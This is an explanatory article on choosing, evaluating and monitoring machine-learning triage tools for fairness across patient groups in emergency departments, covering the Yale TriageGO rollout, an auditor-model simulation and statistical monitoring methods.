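Kaiser Permanente Northern California is developing a triage tool for 21 emergency departments. According to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a project page from the US government health research agency AHRQ, the team will favour models with "the best performance and least biased predictors". Checking a model's inputs is sensible but can't replace comparing its errors. Biesboer and colleagues' model missed far more older patients, probably because of its threshold, and a review of its inputs would not have revealed this problem.

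### Three models with the same overtriage

In an invented example, a hospital tests three models on 900 severely injured patients from group A and 100 from group B. Each model has an overall false positive rate of 35%.

| Model | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Overall sensitivity | Gap | Severe cases missed, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88% | 82% | 87.4% | 6 points | 108 and 18 |
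| Shallow boosted trees | 92% | 84% | 91.2% | 8 points | 72 and 16 |
| Deep boosted trees | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 12 points | 72 and 20 |

Both boosted models have a wider gap between the groups than the logistic regression, but only the deep trees miss more patients in group B than it does. The shallow trees do as well as the deep ones in group A and better in group B, so the hospital has no reason to choose the deep trees. If it chose by the gap alone, it would pick the logistic regression, which misses 36 more patients in group A and two more in group B than the shallow trees do.

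These results are uncertain, especially for group B. Suppose the shallow trees find eight of group B's severe cases that the logistic regression misses, and miss six that the regression finds. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity is −5 to 9 points, so group B could be better or worse off with the shallow trees. If the models disagree at the same rate in group A, the interval there is about 2 to 6 points, which is a clear benefit.

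Measuring the difference in group B to within 2 points would take about 1,340 severe cases from that group. With only 100, the test can rule out a loss of 10 points for either boosted model, but not a loss of 5. A hospital with so few cases could pool results with other hospitals testing the same models, or run the shallow trees silently for longer.

If the shallow trees' advantage in group A had also been within the uncertainty, the logistic regression would be the better choice because it needs less data to refit and is easier to check by reading it. Ease of use can also decide between models that perform similarly, especially if one needs inputs that an ambulance crew has to stop and collect.

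### The gap or the worst-off group

The main argument for judging models by the gap is that equally injured patients have an equal claim to care. A hospital that accepts a wider gap because both groups gain is still giving one group most of the benefit. A wide gap can also be a sign of a fault that developers could fix, such as too few records from group B, and they have less reason to look for it if models aren't judged by the gap.

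The gap also matters for practical reasons in triage, because patients compete for the same surgeons, beds and scanners. Of the 38 additional severe cases that the shallow trees find, 36 are in group A. On a busy night, those patients could delay treatment for group B patients whom either model would have flagged. Sensitivity in group B could therefore rise while its patients wait longer. This argument is weaker in a hospital with spare capacity.

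The argument for judging a model by its worst-off group is that delay harms a missed patient, whatever happens to patients in other groups. Choosing the logistic regression for its narrower gap would harm patients in both groups, including the group the choice was supposed to protect. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Judging models only by the worst-off group can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a fourth model finds 85% of severe cases in both groups. It has no gap between groups and the highest worst-group sensitivity, but it finds only one more severe case in group B than the shallow trees do, and 63 fewer in group A. Few hospitals would accept that trade. Worst-group sensitivity is also usually the least certain result, because the worst-off group is often small.

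Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare group B's care with group A's or with the care group B would get without the new model. For undertriage, the second comparison matters more because it shows whether patients would be better or worse off. A hospital should therefore first rule out models that are worse than current triage for any group. It should then look for the model that misses the fewest patients overall, and use the gap between groups to choose between models with similar totals. Where trauma teams are often overstretched, it should give the gap more weight and compare how long each group waits for treatment.

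### The Yale implementation

A model's test results can't show how nurses will use it. At different times between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System introduced TriageGO, the tool that Teeple and colleagues studied at Johns Hopkins. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works from a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems.

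The tool recommends level I or II if the predicted risk of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital) or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it uses the predicted chance of admission to help choose among levels III to V. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can choose a different level.

*Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025), the original evaluation, compared the 180 days before and after each department adopted the tool. The table uses its counts as reported by Levin and colleagues.

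| Triage level | Before, 83,404 visits | After, 91,244 visits |
|---|---|---|
| I or II | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| III | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| IV or V | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The evaluation attributed about 16 minutes of that reduction to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the tool made triage more equitable. *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients.

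These second-hand figures are weak evidence. The post doesn't give the starting sensitivities, so a reader can't tell whether the gap closed, and it doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of severe cases. If sensitivity was about 80% and White patients had three times as many severe cases as Black patients, the study would have needed nearly 600 severe cases among Black patients in each period to distinguish the 5.3-point difference from chance.

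Nurses put a smaller share of patients on levels I and II than before, so if sensitivity did rise, the overall counts suggest that the tool improved how nurses ranked them. Confirming this for Black patients would require the same counts by race.

The largest change was the rise in levels IV and V, where the tool's recommendations depend on predicted admission. If doctors admit some groups less often than comparable patients, as in the Boston studies, the tool could send too many patients from those groups to the low-priority stream. Checking sensitivity for high-severity cases might not reveal this, so a hospital should also check how many patients in each group on levels IV and V later need admission.

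The before-and-after design makes it hard to attribute any of these changes to the tool. If the dates Levin and colleagues give are the first and last launches, the study compared a mostly winter period before the launch with a mostly summer one after it in at least two of the three departments. The earliest pre-launch period also included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Because the launches were staggered, researchers could compare departments with and without the tool in the same months, which would remove much of the seasonal difference.

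*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and judged Hinson and colleagues' study to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it had no comparison group. The only randomised trial in the review tested remote triage, not a prediction model. The review's projection that AI triage could reduce missed critical illness in some minority groups draws partly on Hinson and colleagues' results, so it does not independently support them.

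Many of the researchers have ties to the tool's maker. Johns Hopkins University developed the tool and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. Hinson and Levin are due royalties and work for another Danaher company. They are among the three of the equity study's seven authors who list a post at Beckman Coulter, also part of Danaher. These ties make an independent evaluation more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

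### When nurses follow a model unevenly

A model that is equally sensitive for two groups can still lead to unequal triage if nurses trust it more for one group than for the other, and testing the model alone would not reveal this gap. In an invented example, nurses alone identify 75% of severe cases in both groups, and the model flags a further 20% of severe cases that they missed. If nurses accept those flags for 80% of the patients in group A but only 40% in group B, final sensitivity is 91% in group A and 83% in group B.

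Levin and colleagues don't report how often Yale's nurses followed the recommendations. To find out, a hospital needs to record three triage levels for each patient: the nurse's level before seeing the recommendation, the model's level, and the final level. If nurses see the recommendation before making their own judgement, the hospital can still count how often they depart from it in each group, but it can't tell what they would have chosen without it.

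### Hiding doubtful predictions

Some researchers have proposed hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians don't rely on them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested the idea in a simulation with emergency records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. Boosted trees predicted either critical outcomes at triage (death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours) or readmission within 30 days of discharge. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that were probably wrong or highly uncertain.

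The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how they would respond to the predictions; no clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction of higher risk for patients who were elderly, had many medicines or chronic conditions, or had a severe complaint. They accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else, and never lowered a patient's priority.

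The table gives AUROCs for the boosted trees. The last column shows the best of three ways of choosing which predictions to hide.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
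| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

In three of the four settings, results were better when some predictions were hidden from clinicians than when clinicians worked without the model. For triage, showing every prediction gave even better results, because the model was more accurate than the clinicians and hiding its predictions removed useful information. For discharge, the clinicians were more accurate than the model, and showing them every prediction made the results much worse.

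Brown and colleagues measured fairness by summing the average absolute odds differences for race, age and gender. Where the model outperformed clinicians, hiding some of its predictions improved on clinicians' own accuracy without making decisions less fair. Where clinicians outperformed the model, their own decisions were either fairer than those made with some predictions hidden or not significantly different in fairness. A hospital should therefore find out whether its model or its staff are more accurate at a task before deciding which predictions to show staff.

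The fairness results depend partly on the simulation's rules. Simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about elderly patients but often ignored those about younger ones, which could itself create a gap between age groups. Adding the three differences also hides which group was worse off.

The discharge results look doubtful for another reason. About half of the patients counted as readmitted within 30 days, a very high share, and clinicians' decisions to admit or discharge predicted this outcome almost perfectly. The outcome may partly reflect those same decisions, which would make clinicians look more accurate than they were.

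An auditor could also hide predictions more often for a small group, leaving its patients with less help from the model. Brown and colleagues did not find this harm, but they acknowledge that it could occur and that clinicians might misread a missing prediction. They suggest a trial comparing no predictions, all predictions and only selected predictions.

### What to monitor

A model that passes every test can still become less accurate as patients, staff or record-keeping change, so a hospital should track the model's accuracy separately for each group.

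| Measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false positive rate of the model | The model ranks patients less well, or its threshold no longer suits them |
| The same two rates for final triage decisions | Nurses follow the model more for some groups than others |
| Observed severe cases divided by the number predicted | Predicted risks have become too low (above 1) or too high (below 1) |
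| Share of patients flagged, and share with each input missing | The patients or the records have changed |
| Waiting time at each triage level | Patients with the same level no longer get equally prompt care |
| Later admissions, transfers and deaths among low-priority patients | Triage is missing severe cases |

Missing inputs need their own check because, as Teeple and colleagues found, fuller medical histories can change the gap in missed admissions. Waiting times matter because patients with the same triage level may not get the same care. Physician's Weekly describes a study by Yale's Rohit Sangal and colleagues, who used 314,763 emergency visits to examine how often other patients went ahead of someone against the rules of the queue. After adjustment, this happened 5% more often to Black and Hispanic patients, 6% more often to patients whose main language was Spanish, and 11% more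 often to those with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes.

Monitoring should include some intersectional groups. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two models meant to identify patients who might benefit from planning end-of-life care. The audit found no difference in performance between men and women, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other".

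### How many severe cases monitoring needs

Suppose a model's expected sensitivity is 85% in a group with 50 severe cases a year. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Fall in sensitivity | Severe cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 85% to 65% | 25 | 6 months |
| From 85% to 75% | 91 | 22 months |
| From 85% to 80% | 342 | Nearly 7 years |

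One hospital can therefore detect a severe drop in a model's performance for a small group within months, but may never detect a modest one. Hospitals that use the same model can detect declines sooner by pooling their counts, provided they also check whether the model performs much worse at one hospital than at the rest.

The share of patients flagged gives an earlier warning than sensitivity because it is calculated from all patients, not only the severe cases. At the English rate of severe injury, a group with 50 severe cases a year would have about 134 injured patients a month. That is enough to detect a fall in the share flagged from 35% to 25% in one month, whereas detecting an equally large fall in sensitivity would take nearly two years. Fewer flags could mean that the patients are less badly hurt, so the next step is to check the inputs and review some cases.

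Frequent checks also increase false alarms. If a hospital ran 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A cumulative sum chart instead keeps a running total across months. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, the hospital adds 0.51 to the total for each severe case the model misses and subtracts 0.13 for each one it finds, never letting the total go below zero. The total tends to fall while sensitivity is 85% and to rise if sensitivity drops to 75%. The hospital can use simulations to set an alarm limit high enough to keep false alarms rare.

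### When to stop or refit

The hospital should switch the model off at once if a software fault corrupts its inputs or if using it makes triage clearly worse for any group than it was before. Sensitivity below the minimum is not always enough reason to switch it off. For example, a model that finds 76% of a group's severe cases falls below an 80% minimum, but switching it off would harm that group if nurses alone find only 65%. The hospital could keep using the model while repairing it and ask nurses to reassess patients in that group whom the model rates low priority.

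Developers can use the pattern of errors to help decide what to repair. If predicted risks are too high or too low but the model still ranks patients well in every group, recalibration or a new threshold may be enough. If the model now ranks patients less accurately in one group, developers should look for changes in that group's patients or inputs and then refit the model. If the model's sensitivity is steady but the sensitivity of final decisions has fallen, the cause is probably how nurses use the recommendations, and refitting the model would not help.

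Refitting is risky because the model has already influenced the new records. A patient the model flags may get treatment early enough to avoid intensive care, and then look like a false alarm. In trauma, flagged patients may also get more scans, so staff find and record more of their injuries, while injuries in unflagged patients go unrecorded. Refitting the model to these records could reinforce its mistakes.

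As a partial safeguard, clinicians can review a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients in each group without seeing the model's recommendation. They should judge whether each patient needed urgent care on arrival, not only whether the patient later received it. Developers can use these reviews to check the outcome labels before refitting the model. They should then compare the new model with the old one on recent patients left out of the training data, applying the same group minimums as in the original selection.
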